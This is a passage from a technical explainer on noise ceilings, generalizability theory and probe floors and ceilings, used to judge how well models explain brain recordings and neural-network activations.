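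The ceiling and the score can mistakenly refer to different targets, as they did in a 2014 study of models of the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. The study averaged the human data across participants before scoring the models, but its ceiling reflected the variation between individual participants. In *Noise ceiling on the crossvalidated performance of reweighted models of representational dissimilarity*, Storrs, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2020) calculated a suitable ceiling, and the best model no longer reached its lower edge, although the shortfall was not statistically significant. They concluded that the original claim that the model "fully explains" the data appeared overstated.

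### Repeats with different signals

All the methods for predicting responses began from the assumption that every repeat contains the same signal. Maier and colleagues worked out what happens when it does not. They describe each repeat as a mixture:

Yᵢ = bᵢ + wᵢ₁φ₁ + wᵢ₂φ₂ + … + Eᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the series of measurements in repeat i at one point in the brain, and bᵢ is a constant. The φ terms are underlying signals that the inputs produce, such as a response to speech or to faces. They are uncorrelated with one another, and each has variance 1. The weights w give the strength of each signal in repeat i, and Eᵢ is noise.

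In the *homogeneous regime*, the weights are the same in every repeat. Showing one person the same pictures repeatedly comes close to this. In the *heterogeneous regime*, the weights vary between repeats. This is normal when the repeats come from different people, and it can also happen when one person returns for another session or becomes familiar with the pictures.

Suppose, for example, that activity at some point in the brain rises with speech in all viewers of a film. It also rises with faces in half of the viewers and falls with faces in the other half. The weights are (1, 1) for the first group and (1, −1) for the second, and the noise variance is 2. Each viewer's signal has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so a model fitted separately to each viewer could reach a correlation of √(2/4) = 0.71.

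The average over many viewers keeps the response to speech and loses the response to faces. Its weights are (1, 0). Leave-one-out and trial-to-mean correlation both compare a viewer with this average, so both miss half of the viewer's signal, however many people take part. The general result is that, with many repeats, both estimates approach

true ceiling × cosine similarity between the repeat's weights and the average weights

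Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. In the example it is 0.71, so the estimated ceiling is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.50. A perfect model of each viewer would appear to explain 141% of what was possible. The trial-to-mean value is an upper bound in the homogeneous regime, but here it is below the true ceiling.

Similarity analysis does not have this particular bias, because a model produces the same matrix for every participant. The average matrix is therefore the right comparison.

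The ceilings for averaged data suffer less. Let W be the sum of the squared average weights and V the variance of the weights across repeats, added up over the underlying signals. For long recordings, the true ceiling and the across-trial variance estimate are

true ceiling: √( W / (W + Var(E)/n) )

estimate: √( (W − V/(n − 1)) / (W + Var(E)/n) )

The method wrongly counts differences in weights as noise, and the error shrinks as n grows. With four viewers in the example, the true ceiling is 0.82 and the estimate is 0.67. With ten, they are 0.91 and 0.86. The split-half method has the same bias when it averages over all possible splits. It gives a slightly higher value if the two halves differ in overall variance, but Maier and colleagues found that the difference was small in real recordings.

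Only leave-one-out prediction can reach the true single-repeat ceiling in the heterogeneous regime, because its regression can recombine other people's signals. In the example, adding the recordings of one viewer from each group isolates the response to speech, and subtracting them isolates the response to faces. The regression can rebuild any viewer's signal from these two responses. With unlimited data, the estimate falls short only by the part of the signal that no combination of the other recordings can reproduce.

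Real recordings are too short for this. Each additional person adds hundreds of predictors, and a regression with many predictors and few time points fits noise and predicts new data badly. The exponential curve does not account for this growing error, and it also levels off faster than the estimates do. Both faults make the extrapolated ceiling too low. Maier and colleagues suggest this is one reason published scores for language models often exceed ceilings estimated by this method.

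### Tests on brain recordings

Maier and colleagues then examined the estimators on three sets of recordings. Two sets, one from fMRI and one from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, used pictures from a collection called THINGS. The third was recorded with fMRI while people watched the first episode of the television series *Sherlock*.

| Recording | Repeats | Inputs | Measured responses |
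|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS fMRI | 12, all from one person | 100 pictures | 1,049 points in V1, an early visual area |
| THINGS EEG | 80, all from one person | 200 pictures | 1,700 combinations of electrode and time |
| *Sherlock* fMRI | 16 people, once each | 1,976 time points | 296 points in V1 and 327 in the inferior temporal cortex |

Nobody knows the true noise ceilings of real brain recordings, so the researchers also simulated recordings with known ceilings and tuned them to resemble each real dataset. They assumed equal weights for the two THINGS datasets and varied the weights between simulated viewers for *Sherlock*.

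The results on the artificial THINGS data matched the theory. The across-trial variance and split-half estimates matched the true ceiling, except when the signal was weak and there were few repeats, where they overestimated it. Leave-one-out correlation approached the single-repeat ceiling from below, and trial-to-mean correlation approached it from above. The curves from the real THINGS recordings had the same shape.

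In the artificial *Sherlock* data, the estimates for averaged responses were too low, though the error shrank as the number of viewers grew. The trial-to-mean value fell below the true ceiling at about eight viewers and stayed below it with more. Leave-one-out prediction gave higher values than leave-one-out correlation in both brain regions in the real data, but in the artificial data it levelled off far below the true ceiling, so extrapolating it would not have corrected the underestimate.

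This is stronger evidence for the formulas than for any particular ceiling for the real recordings, because many combinations of settings reproduce the same curves with different true ceilings. For averaged responses, the true ceiling could lie anywhere between the across-trial variance estimate and 1, depending on how much the weights vary. The THINGS repeats also came from several sessions, so even those recordings may not be fully homogeneous. The higher values from leave-one-out prediction do not establish the true ceiling, because a regression can also improve its predictions by averaging out noise across neighbouring points.

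The recommendations follow from these biases.

| | Score against averaged repeats | Score against single repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Same signal in every repeat | Across-trial variance, with no systematic error in long recordings | Leave-one-out correlation as a lower bound and trial-to-mean correlation as an upper bound |
| Signal varies between repeats | Across-trial variance, as a lower bound | The highest of leave-one-out correlation, leave-one-out prediction and its variants, as a lower bound |

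The variants use fewer predictors, such as the same point in each of the other brains, which reduces overfitting errors. Picking the highest of several estimates favours estimates inflated by chance, so Maier and colleagues recommend choosing on separate validation data. They prefer the across-trial variance to the split-half method when the number of repeats is odd.

When only a lower bound is available, they recommend reporting an interval. Suppose a model's correlation is 0.40 and the lower bound on the ceiling is 0.50. The true ceiling is between 0.50 and 1, so the normalised score is between 0.40/1 = 0.40 and 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. They cap the upper end of the interval at 1. Reporting only 0.80 would present the most favourable possibility as the result.

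The choice of regime also depends on the claim. Maier and colleagues count everything reproducible within a person as signal, including responses peculiar to that person, which suits a model fitted to each individual. A researcher who claims to have captured what brains have in common should count only the signal that people share, and the true ceiling for that claim is lower.

### Scores above the ceiling

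No explanation can be expected to beat the true ceiling, but scores above an estimated ceiling are common. Walters, King and colleagues (2022) report many such scores in *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models*. They labelled 44 tasks with 36 features describing what each requires, such as recognising written words or planning a movement. For each of 23 people, they fitted a model that predicts activity across the brain's outer layer from these labels, training on 42 tasks at a time and testing on the remaining two.

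The ceiling for each task and person was the square root of the correlation between maps from different scanning sessions. The predicted maps correlated with the measured ones at 0.71 on average, against an average ceiling of 0.80, but the model exceeded the ceiling in 176 of the 1,012 task-person combinations (17.4%).

Walters and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that chance may have made some ceilings too low for the five people with the least reliable maps, who made up 22% of the group but accounted for 42% of the cases. The second is that when the model had to predict one version of a task, it had often learned from the other two. Five tasks came in three versions each, such as easy, medium and hard mental rotation, and these 15 versions were about a third of the tasks but accounted for 70% of the cases.

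The second explanation is incomplete. Learning from a similar task can bring a prediction closer to the signal, but even the exact signal cannot be expected to beat a correct ceiling. A very good prediction may exceed the ceiling because the ceiling is slightly too low, or because the training and test data share noise. Shared noise is possible here because the researchers calculated every map relative to rest. An error in a session's resting measurement would affect all the maps from that session, including those used for training, but would not contribute to the signal estimated from the correlation between sessions.

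Chance alone can produce many corrected scores above 1. In Pospisil and Bair's simulation, a perfect model's corrected score exceeded 1 about half the time, as it must for the scores to average exactly 1. When the signal is weak, the score can be far above 1. One of their motion-sensitive neurons gave a corrected score of 1.81, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 1. Such a result means the recording contains too little signal to judge the model.

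Replacing every value above 1 with 1 biases an average over many targets. For a set of perfect models, it would remove the overestimates and leave the underestimates, so their average would be less than 1. Pospisil and Bair therefore keep the impossible values when they calculate averages. Cutting off the upper end of Maier and colleagues' interval does not cause this bias, because that end is a limit on one score.

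If the excess is concentrated among the least reliable targets and disappears with more repeats, sampling error is the likely cause. An excess that persists on well-measured targets is a reason to check whether the ceiling applies to averages or single repeats, whether the signal varies between repeats, and whether noise from the test data has reached the predictions. Until those checks are done, the score does not show that the explanation is complete, because that conclusion depends on a ceiling that may be wrong.

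## What counts as a repeated measurement of a neural network

The estimators in the previous section all require repeated measurements. Rerunning an open model on the same input normally gives identical activations, so the ceiling is 1. That ceiling is right only for a claim about those particular activations. A useful repeat has to change something that the claim should hold across.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a deterministic language model judge gives the same mark every time, so its repeat reliability is 1.000. Measuring it again with reworded instructions shows how much its marks depend on the wording.

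Researchers can vary at least five things, and each gives a ceiling for a different claim.

| What changes between repeats | What stays the same | Claim that the ceiling fits |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly sampled outputs | Network, prompt and settings | How this network tends to answer these prompts |
| Conditions on a company's servers | Prompt, settings and model name | How this service tends to answer, while the model behind it stays the same |
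| Random draws inside an estimation method | Network and inputs | What the method finds in this network with these inputs |
| The sample of inputs | Network and method | How this network treats inputs of this kind |
| Training seed | Training recipe and test inputs | What networks trained this way have in common |

### Sampled outputs and hosted models

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a program then picks one, usually at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely words. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely word.

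Hosted models can give different answers to identical prompts even at temperature zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of such runs for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and about 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. This happens partly because computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch, but users do not control which batch their request joins.

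These small differences matter most when no single word is much more likely than the others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible variation in probabilities close to 0 or 1 and substantial variation in those between 0.2 and 0.8. A ceiling estimated from prompts with one obvious answer may therefore be too high for prompts with several similarly likely answers.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used repeated answers to test whether irrelevant text disturbs different models in the same way. They put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of meaningless made-up words before a question and measured how the chance of a correct answer changed. They tested eight models on four sets of questions, with up to 500 questions from each. Every model answered each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten texts.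 Average accuracy usually changed little, but accuracy on some questions rose or fell sharply.

Twenty answers give a rough estimate of a probability, so the measured change for each question is noisy. Zhang and colleagues randomly split both groups of answers in half, calculated the changes separately from each half, and correlated the two results across questions, averaging over 200 splits. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the correlation averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.60 to 0.87 across models. The averages on the other three sets were 0.62, 0.60 and 0.50. The Spearman–Brown correction raises the lowest MMLU-Pro value from 0.60 to 0.75.

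On MMLU-Pro, the changes in different models had an average correlation of 0.00. Noise weakens correlations, but with both reliabilities at 0.75 or more, a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as at least 0.22. The models therefore really do change their answers on different questions, and an explanation based only on the question is unlikely to predict which answers a model will change.

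The argument is weaker where the models changed less. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the split-half correlation was only 0.22 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.32 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or 0.36 and 0.48 after correction. At those values, a true correlation of 0.30 between the two models would shrink to about 0.13, which could easily go undetected with 190 questions.

Zhang and colleagues split the answers in a way that could put two answers to the same added text in different halves, so effects specific to that text partly counted as signal. Their ceiling therefore applies better to these ten texts than to irrelevant text in general. When they compared made-up words with random tokens, web pages, and earlier questions and answers, the changes in GPT-5.4 had an average correlation of only 0.37 between kinds of text, compared with a split-half correlation of 0.73 for made-up words alone.

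They also compared the size of each change with the model's uncertainty before the text was added. The correlation was 0.66 when both estimates used the same answers, but only 0.21 when they used separate answers. Shared noise had inflated the first figure, and smaller samples made the second noisier. The estimated ceiling for the second comparison was about 0.43, so the observed correlation was about half the maximum the data could have shown.

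### Random draws and samples of inputs

Some interpretability methods use random numbers. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure that tests 1,000 random deletions per run to find *circuits*, which are small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Across 40 runs for each of 100 kinds of image, an average of 97.3% of the components found in either of two runs appeared in both. The random draws within the method therefore made little difference here, although overlap is not a correlation and does not convert directly into a noise ceiling.

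Variation across inputs can be signal or noise, depending on the claim. In the sentence-deletion example, the explanation predicts a different value for each sentence, so it has to account for the differences between sentences. If the claim is instead that one component matters more than another, the target is each component's average importance over many inputs. Those averages would change with a different sample of inputs, and that change is noise.

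A deterministic network's score still depends on which questions are in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise from the noise of generating different answers to the same question. Suppose two models take the same test of 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. If a model answers half of all possible questions correctly, its score on a random set of 100 will vary with a standard deviation of 5, even if it always gives the same answer to the same question. A difference of two questions is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

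*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact effect of intervening on each connection in GPT-2 small for many inputs. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. Averaging over 100 inputs would reduce the uncertainty to about 5% of the mean, but a circuit contains only the connections above a cut-off, so small errors can add or remove connections near the cut-off. The paper also drew new samples from the same data with replacement and searched for circuits with a faster, approximate method. The average overlap between these circuits was only 0.561.

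In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) asked how finely researchers can locate importance in models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models always generated the most likely next token, so the only random element was the choice of problems used to measure importance. Mishra removed groups of neurons and recorded how much less probable the reasoning text became. He split the problems in half and ranked the groups by importance on each half.

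| Neurons in each group | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

With larger groups, the correlation stayed above 0.8. The Spearman–Brown correction, used as a rough guide, gives a reliability of 0.11 for single neurons and 0.88 for groups of 100. Even a perfect explanation of single neurons would have an expected R² of at most about 0.11 when scored against these measurements.

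Single neurons are hard to measure reliably, partly because their effects are very small. The median effect was 0.000024, while changes about the size of a rounding error had effects of around 0.0001. The effects are also not additive. In all 50 groups of 100 neurons, the individual effects summed to a negative number, but removing the whole group had a positive effect in 45 cases. Grouping therefore makes the target more reliable but also changes it, so a repeatable score for a group does not support claims about the neurons inside it.

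These results come from one family of models. The gradient-based scores that Mishra used for neurons had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with the effects of removing those neurons, so the scoring method may account for some of the instability.

### Variation between trained networks

Neuroscientists who compare neural networks with brains usually estimate the noise in the brain recordings and treat the network as exact. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, argue that this misses an important source of noise, the variation between training seeds. Their ceiling, *integrated reliability*, is Spearman's limit √(ρ_A × ρ_B) from earlier. The network's reliability, ρ_A, is how consistent copies of the network are in what they learn when they start from different random weights.

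Chen and Bonner tested this ceiling on simulated networks and brains whose true similarity they knew. The simulated data had many dimensions, meaning separate patterns of activity, and they could change the similarity and reliability of each. The correlation between network and brain reached the ceiling when poor reliability was the only thing limiting it, but stayed well below the ceiling when the two truly differed, even for the most reliable dimensions.

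They then compared image-recognition networks trained from different seeds with fMRI recordings of the visual cortex. The most reliable dimensions were also the most similar. Similarity fell quickly from the strongest dimensions to the weaker ones, although many of the weaker ones were still reliable in both networks and brains. Noise therefore cannot explain all of the mismatch. A related conference abstract, *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex* (Chen and Bonner, 2024), extends the ceiling to cover variation between trials, people and trained networks together.

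Copies can vary widely. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* trained 30 copies of one design from different seeds and compared each copy's arrangement of 332 concepts with a model of human similarity judgements. Single copies correlated with the human model at 0.06 to 0.07 on average, but the average of all 30 arrangements correlated at 0.29. This suggests that most of the arrangement in any one copy was specific to its seed.

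The ceilings for comparing one copy with one person's brain recordings ranged from 0.24 to 0.27, depending on the brain region and the part of the network. They are probably too high, because the calculation uses each copy's correlation with the average of the others as that copy's reliability. With many copies, this correlation is close to the square root of the reliability. The researchers squared the corresponding correlation for people but not the one for copies.

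A result can also be consistent across seeds but uncertain because of the choice of inputs. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares trained and untrained image networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, using five seeds for each. All the networks with standard training scored higher than all the untrained ones, with a lowest trained score of 0.00865 and a highest untrained score of 0.00725. But after allowing for the choice of pictures, the interval for the untrained score minus the trained score ran from −0.014 to 0.004, so the untrained networks might have scored higher with different pictures.

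The ceiling can depend on the seed. In *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026), which compares representations of neural activity across people, the lower estimate of the ceiling ranged from 0.252 to 0.456 across seeds. The gap between the score and the ceiling can also mislead. When the researchers put more weight on making the representations similar in training, the score fell from 0.153 to 0.135, but the ceiling fell further, so the gap narrowed by 0.057.

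### One dataset with several ceilings

Suppose a researcher trains several networks from one recipe and, in each network, measures the effect of deleting each of many sentences. The researcher also words the question in several ways and runs each combination more than once. They can then divide the between-sentence variance into parts. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity no effect depends on a particular combination of network and wording.

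| Part of the sentence effects | Variance |
|---|---|
| The same in all networks and wordings | 5 |
| Specific to one network | 3 |
| Specific to one wording | 1 |
| Different in each run | 1 |
| Total | 10 |

A single measurement contains all four parts. The ceiling depends on which of them the claim is about.

| Claim | Signal variance | Highest R² | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| This network, this wording | 5 + 3 + 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
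| This network, any wording | 5 + 3 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Networks trained this way, this wording | 5 + 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Networks trained this way, any wording | 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

An explanation with an R² of 0.45 accounts for half of the explainable variance under the first claim and 90% of it under the last. Both figures are correct, so a report has to state the claim along with the ceiling. The lower ceilings apply only to explanations that make the same predictions for every network or wording. An explanation fitted to one network can exceed the 0.60 ceiling by predicting that network's peculiarities, in which case it should be compared with the ceiling for a claim about that network.

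Psychometricians have a general method for such problems, *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s. In this theory, the *object of measurement* is the set of things whose differences count as signal, usually the students in educational testing and the sentences in the example. A *facet* is a condition of the measurement that could have been different, such as the examiner, the training seed or the wording.

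The researcher then decides whether each facet is random or fixed. A random facet is a sample from a larger set to which the conclusion should extend. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats writing tasks and raters as random for this reason. A fixed facet includes only the conditions studied. Fixing a facet moves its variance from the noise to the signal, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) notes for the two essay tasks in its data. That study uses the same random seed throughout, so its reliability figures do not include variation between seeds.

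If the networks and wordings are both random, the *generalizability coefficient* is

G = V_S / (V_S + V_SN/n_N + V_SW/n_W + V_E/n)

V_S is the variance of the sentence effects that all conditions share. V_SN and V_SW are the variances of the sentence effects specific to a network and to a wording, respectively, and V_E is the variance between runs. The researcher averages over n_N networks, n_W wordings and n measurements in total. G is the ceiling for R² against that average. With only one facet, the formula reduces to Spearman–Brown.

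*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies this to the safety scores of five language models. Each model took four tests in four *scaffolds*, which are programs that organise how a model works through a task. The coefficient was 0.251, so only about a quarter of the variance in the models' average scores reflected differences that should carry over to other tests and scaffolds. The largest source of variation was that different models did well on different tests. But with only five models, the coefficient's confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.879.

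A similar decomposition shows why rerunning a test on the same autoencoder can give false confidence. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined a test that tries to predict a property of a text from one autoencoder feature. Five runs on the same autoencoder varied by only 1.2% of the average score. Chanin then trained four variants of an autoencoder from three seeds each and scored them at nine points during training. Differences between the variants accounted for 5% of the variance in this test's scores, while the training seed accounted for 71%. A different variant came first with each seed. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of these shares, but they are enough to show that a comparison using one seed could easily rank the wrong variant first.

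### What more computation can remove

Once researchers have estimated the parts of the variance, they can predict how reliable other designs would be. Psychometricians call this a *decision study*. In the invented example, suppose the claim is about networks trained this way, whatever the wording, and the researcher can take at most ten measurements of each sentence.

| Ten measurements | Highest R² |
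|---|---|
| Ten runs of one network with one wording | 0.55 |
| One network with ten wordings | 0.61 |
| Ten networks with one wording | 0.78 |
| Ten networks, each with a different wording | 0.91 |

Even unlimited runs of one network with one wording would raise the ceiling only to 5/9, or 0.56, because every run shares the peculiarities of that network and that wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that when the measurements are requests to a language model, adding items, wordings or repeats just means making more requests, so researchers can choose freely among them. It recommends a small pilot study to find where the variance comes from. Adding a training seed, however, requires training another network.

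More samples reduce the noise from randomly chosen outputs, and more draws reduce the noise from randomness inside an estimation method. Researchers who run a model themselves can remove the batch effect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that keeps the order of the calculations the same whatever the batch size. Neither repeated sampling nor this software helps if a company replaces the model without changing its name, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists as another reason why hosted models give different answers over time. An average of measurements from before and after the replacement would describe a mixture of two networks.

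More inputs help when the researcher can collect or generate them. With a fixed set of questions, repeated answers make the score on those questions more precise but do not show how the model would do on others. More inputs cannot correct an approximation that makes the same mistake each time. Méloux and colleagues compared exact effects with a fast method that estimates them from gradients. The fast scores varied more between inputs, often by more than their own mean. Averaging over more inputs would reduce the effect of that variation, but the result would approach the mean of the approximation, which may differ from the mean exact effect.

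Averaging can also combine measurements that are better kept separate. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for the circuits that GPT-2 small uses to match a verb to its subject. Their prompts followed several sentence templates, which fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. An average over all the templates would blend two mechanisms and might describe neither. Sampling different prompts from the same template was a separate source of variation, which a more accurate scoring method reduced or left about the same.

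Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Wu and colleagues' result. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits built from whole datasets, where averaging can hide differences between prompts. Variation between templates limits how well any single circuit can do when a claim is about the whole task, but it isn't noise when the claim is about one template.

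The same applies to training seeds, since an average over many networks removes whatever is peculiar to the one that a company has released.

Some disagreement would remain even with unlimited data, because several circuits may reproduce a network's behaviour equally well, and the data then can't identify one of them as correct. Méloux and colleagues call this *non-identifiability* and distinguish it from the instability they measured, which could also come from small samples or approximation errors. If the circuits still disagree as the samples grow and the calculations become exact, non-identifiability becomes the more likely explanation.

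## Probes: what simple inputs predict and what the full input allows

A noise ceiling exists because the target changes from one measurement to the next. Many probe targets are constant, such as a city's coordinates or the board position that a game's rules determine from a list of moves. Labels supplied by people do vary, because people disagree. When the target is measured perfectly, the limits that matter are the information ceiling and the floor, and Garg proposes judging every probe score against both.

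### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Suppose a network receives short descriptions of people, and a probe predicts each person's total income from the activations. Every description states the person's salary but not their investment income, although details about houses and holidays give clues about it. A researcher wants to know whether the network infers investment income.

The method starts with three choices. The target T is the quantity that the probe predicts, in this case total income. The full information I is everything the network receives, which is the whole description. The restricted information O is the part of I that would make a good score uninteresting, which is the stated salary. The floor is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from O, and the information ceiling is the highest that any predictor could reach from I:

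floor = 1 − E[Var(T|O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T|I)] / Var(T)

Var(T|O) is the variance of total income among people with the same stated salary, and E averages it over all salaries. The fraction is therefore the share of the variation that remains once the salary is known. Both formulas are versions of Var(E[Y|X])/Var(Y), the maximum derived earlier for any prediction. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

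U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose that salary and investment income are unrelated and vary equally, and that the descriptions reveal 80% of the variation in investment income. Salary accounts for half of the variation in total income, so the floor is 0.5. That information about investment income adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the ceiling is 0.9. A probe with an R² of 0.7 then has a U of (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5.

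A probe can also score below the floor, which makes U negative.

No probe on a deterministic network can beat the ceiling, which is the best score any function of the input can achieve. The activations are a function of the input and the probe's prediction is a function of the activations, so the prediction is also a function of the input. Knowledge from training can't raise a probe above the ceiling, because the weights are part of that function. They are the same for every input, so they add no information about a particular person. The limit also applies to untrained networks.

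Garg also used recordings from a brain area that responds to arm movement to predict the force on an animal's hand after a machine nudged it. Brain activity may reflect things the experimenters never measured, so the best prediction from their measurements is a useful comparison but not an upper limit.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gave an earlier form of the argument for the ceiling. It applied the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can never add information about something else. The activations of BERT, a language model, therefore cannot contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does. They contain just as much if different sentences always produce different activations. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing for linguistic properties may not be well grounded,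 at least until researchers define what makes information easy to extract.

### How headroom disappears

Headroom can shrink to almost nothing in two ways, which the income example illustrates.

| Case | Variance of investment income (salary = 1) | Share of it that the text reveals | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Investment income hardly varies | 0.04 | 80% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
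| The text has few clues | 1 | 6% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

If investment income hardly varies, it has little effect on the total, and the floor rises to the level of the ceiling. Garg calls this *weak target sensitivity*. A probe could then score 0.95 without providing evidence that the network had inferred anything. *Weak identification* occurs when the text has few clues. The ceiling then falls to the level of the floor, and even a perfect network could score only 0.53.

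Both results hold generally. Let Z be the hidden quantity that the network has to infer, and X the evidence about it that I contains in addition to O. Garg proves two upper limits on the headroom:

headroom ≤ E[L(O)² × Var(Z|O)] / Var(T)

headroom ≤ M² × MI(X; Z|O) / (2 × Var(T))

L(O) is the most that T can change per unit change in Z, so the top limit approaches zero when T barely depends on Z. M is the largest difference that Z can make to T. MI is mutual information, which measures how much X reduces the uncertainty about Z once O is known. The bottom limit approaches zero when X adds almost no information about Z beyond what O provides.

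### A lower score from the same representation

Garg tested the method on a task with exact reference points, and the earlier example of a probe's R² falling from 0.64 to 0.40 comes from that test. The task was meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies of the same effect. Each simulated example had 32 studies. Small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) received each study's estimated effect and its sampling variance, which is the uncertainty due to a limited sample, and learned to predict the overall effect.

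A good estimate gives more weight to more precise studies. Study i should have the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

where σᵢ² is its sampling variance and τ² is the *heterogeneity*, the variance of the true effects from study to study. The networks never received τ². They could only infer it from how widely the reported effects were scattered. The main probe target was the logarithm of the sum of the weights, which indicates how much the studies together reveal about the overall effect. The restricted information was the list of sampling variances, and the reported effects were the additional evidence.

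Garg then changed the data so that sampling variance typically made up 71% of a study's total variance instead of 31%. The table shows the results for the largest network, which had about 794,000 weights.

| Target | Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe R² | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of summed weights | Original | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Log of summed weights | Shifted | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
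| Heterogeneity | Original | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Heterogeneity | Shifted | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

The error in the predicted overall effect rose about twelvefold after the shift, but the probes recovered about the same share of the headroom for both targets. The increases in U are smaller than the variation among the five training seeds.

The shift could have reduced the headroom in both ways. Larger sampling variances make the weights depend less on heterogeneity, which raises the floor, and make heterogeneity harder to identify, which lowers the ceiling. The floor rose by only 0.08 while the ceiling fell by 0.35, so most of the loss came from weak identification. When heterogeneity is the target, weak identification is the only possible cause of a loss in headroom.

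These reference points are exact because Garg wrote the rules of the simulation and could calculate the best predictions by numerical integration. With real data, researchers have to fit predictors to samples of O and I and use the predictors' scores as estimates. Garg tried this on the meta-analysis data and on simulated gene measurements, using the best of several types of predictor each time, and the estimates came close to the exact values.

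### Gene activity in scGPT

The same method applies to scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Its input includes counts of the RNA molecules that each gene produced in each cell. These counts vary because gene activity differs between cells and because of technical noise, which is greater in cells sequenced less deeply. Sequencing depth therefore corresponds to sampling variance, and the real differences in gene activity correspond to heterogeneity. Garg asked whether scGPT's activations reveal those real differences better than depth alone could.

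The true size of the differences is unknown in real data. Garg estimated it from half of the cells and gave scGPT the other half, so that no predictor could repeat the calculation that produced the target.

| Cells | Floor | Ceiling | Probe R² | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, one donor | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Blood, several donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Lung | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
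| Breast | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The raw scores for the two sets of blood cells, 0.81 and 0.57, differ mostly because their floors differ. In both sets, scGPT recovers about half of the headroom.

The true shares may be somewhat higher, because Garg compressed scGPT's activations to 64 numbers before fitting the probe but used all the features for the floor and ceiling. The target is also somewhat noisy because it is estimated from a limited number of cells, so these ceilings reflect unreliable measurement as well as incomplete information.

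### Published probes of language models

Garg then calculated floors for four well-known studies using simple descriptions of the input, such as counts of short runs of letters, without any language model. Garg could not calculate a realistic ceiling, because predicting a city's location from its name requires knowledge that the probe's training examples cannot supply. Garg therefore set the ceiling to 1.

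Gurnee and Tegmark's geography study also covered dates. The table gives their scores for Llama-2 7B and 70B.

| Target | Spelling floor | Probe R² (7B / 70B) | U (7B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
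| Dates of entertainment titles | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

The US results, like the worldwide ones, support the claim that Llama-2 represents location. The New York results do not show that it has a map of the city, because names there often include a borough or a street number, and spelling alone predicts location about as well as the larger model does. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might form such maps, but larger models might also just make better use of the clues in the names.

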